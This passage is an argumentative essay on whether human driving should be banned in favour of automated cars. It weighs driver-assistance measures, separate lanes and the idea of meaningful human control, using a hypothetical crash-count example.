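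The case for banning human driving needs a much stronger premise than the case for letting a car overrule its driver. Automatic emergency braking only has to be better than the driver at braking for a second or two, while a ban requires the car to be safer over whole journeys, on every road and in all the weather conditions the ban covers.

A machine that is safer than the average driver may not be safer than a careful one, because drunk and reckless drivers raise the average crash rate. Supporters of a ban on human driving can answer that the law sets one alcohol limit for everyone rather than testing how well each person drives after three drinks. That answer is persuasive when the difference in risk is large and the burden of obeying is small, but giving up driving would be a far greater burden for some people than staying sober.

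The comparison also depends on the alternatives. Mecacci and colleagues follow Nyholm and Smids, who discuss three ways to make traffic safer when automated and human-driven cars share the road. Automated cars could imitate human drivers, human drivers could behave more like automated cars, or people could keep driving where full automation doesn't work well. The second option could include compulsory assistance such as speed limiters and alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the car.

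Suppose, for illustration, that unaided drivers cause 100 serious crashes, drivers with compulsory assistance would cause 50, and fully automated cars would cause 20. A ban on human driving would prevent 80 crashes compared with unaided driving, but only 30 compared with assisted driving. Good assistance therefore weakens the case for a ban, though less so if many drivers find ways to switch it off.

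Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest another alternative: separate lanes for automated vehicles that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. Such lanes could also protect automated cars from human error without banning human drivers everywhere, although few cities have room for a separate lane on every street.

The requirement of meaningful human control does little by itself to rule out a ban on manual driving. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that the greater safety of permanent automation matters for tracking only if some person or institution, such as the government, has made it a reason that outranks the driver's. Their example is a regulation that forbids manual driving because it is unsafe. Under such a law, a car that refused to let anyone drive would be following human reasons, and it could meet the tracing condition if its makers answered for it. Society would still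 control the cars even though drivers had lost the freedom to drive. Opponents of a ban therefore have to defend that freedom as a value in its own right and show that it is worth the additional risk to other people.
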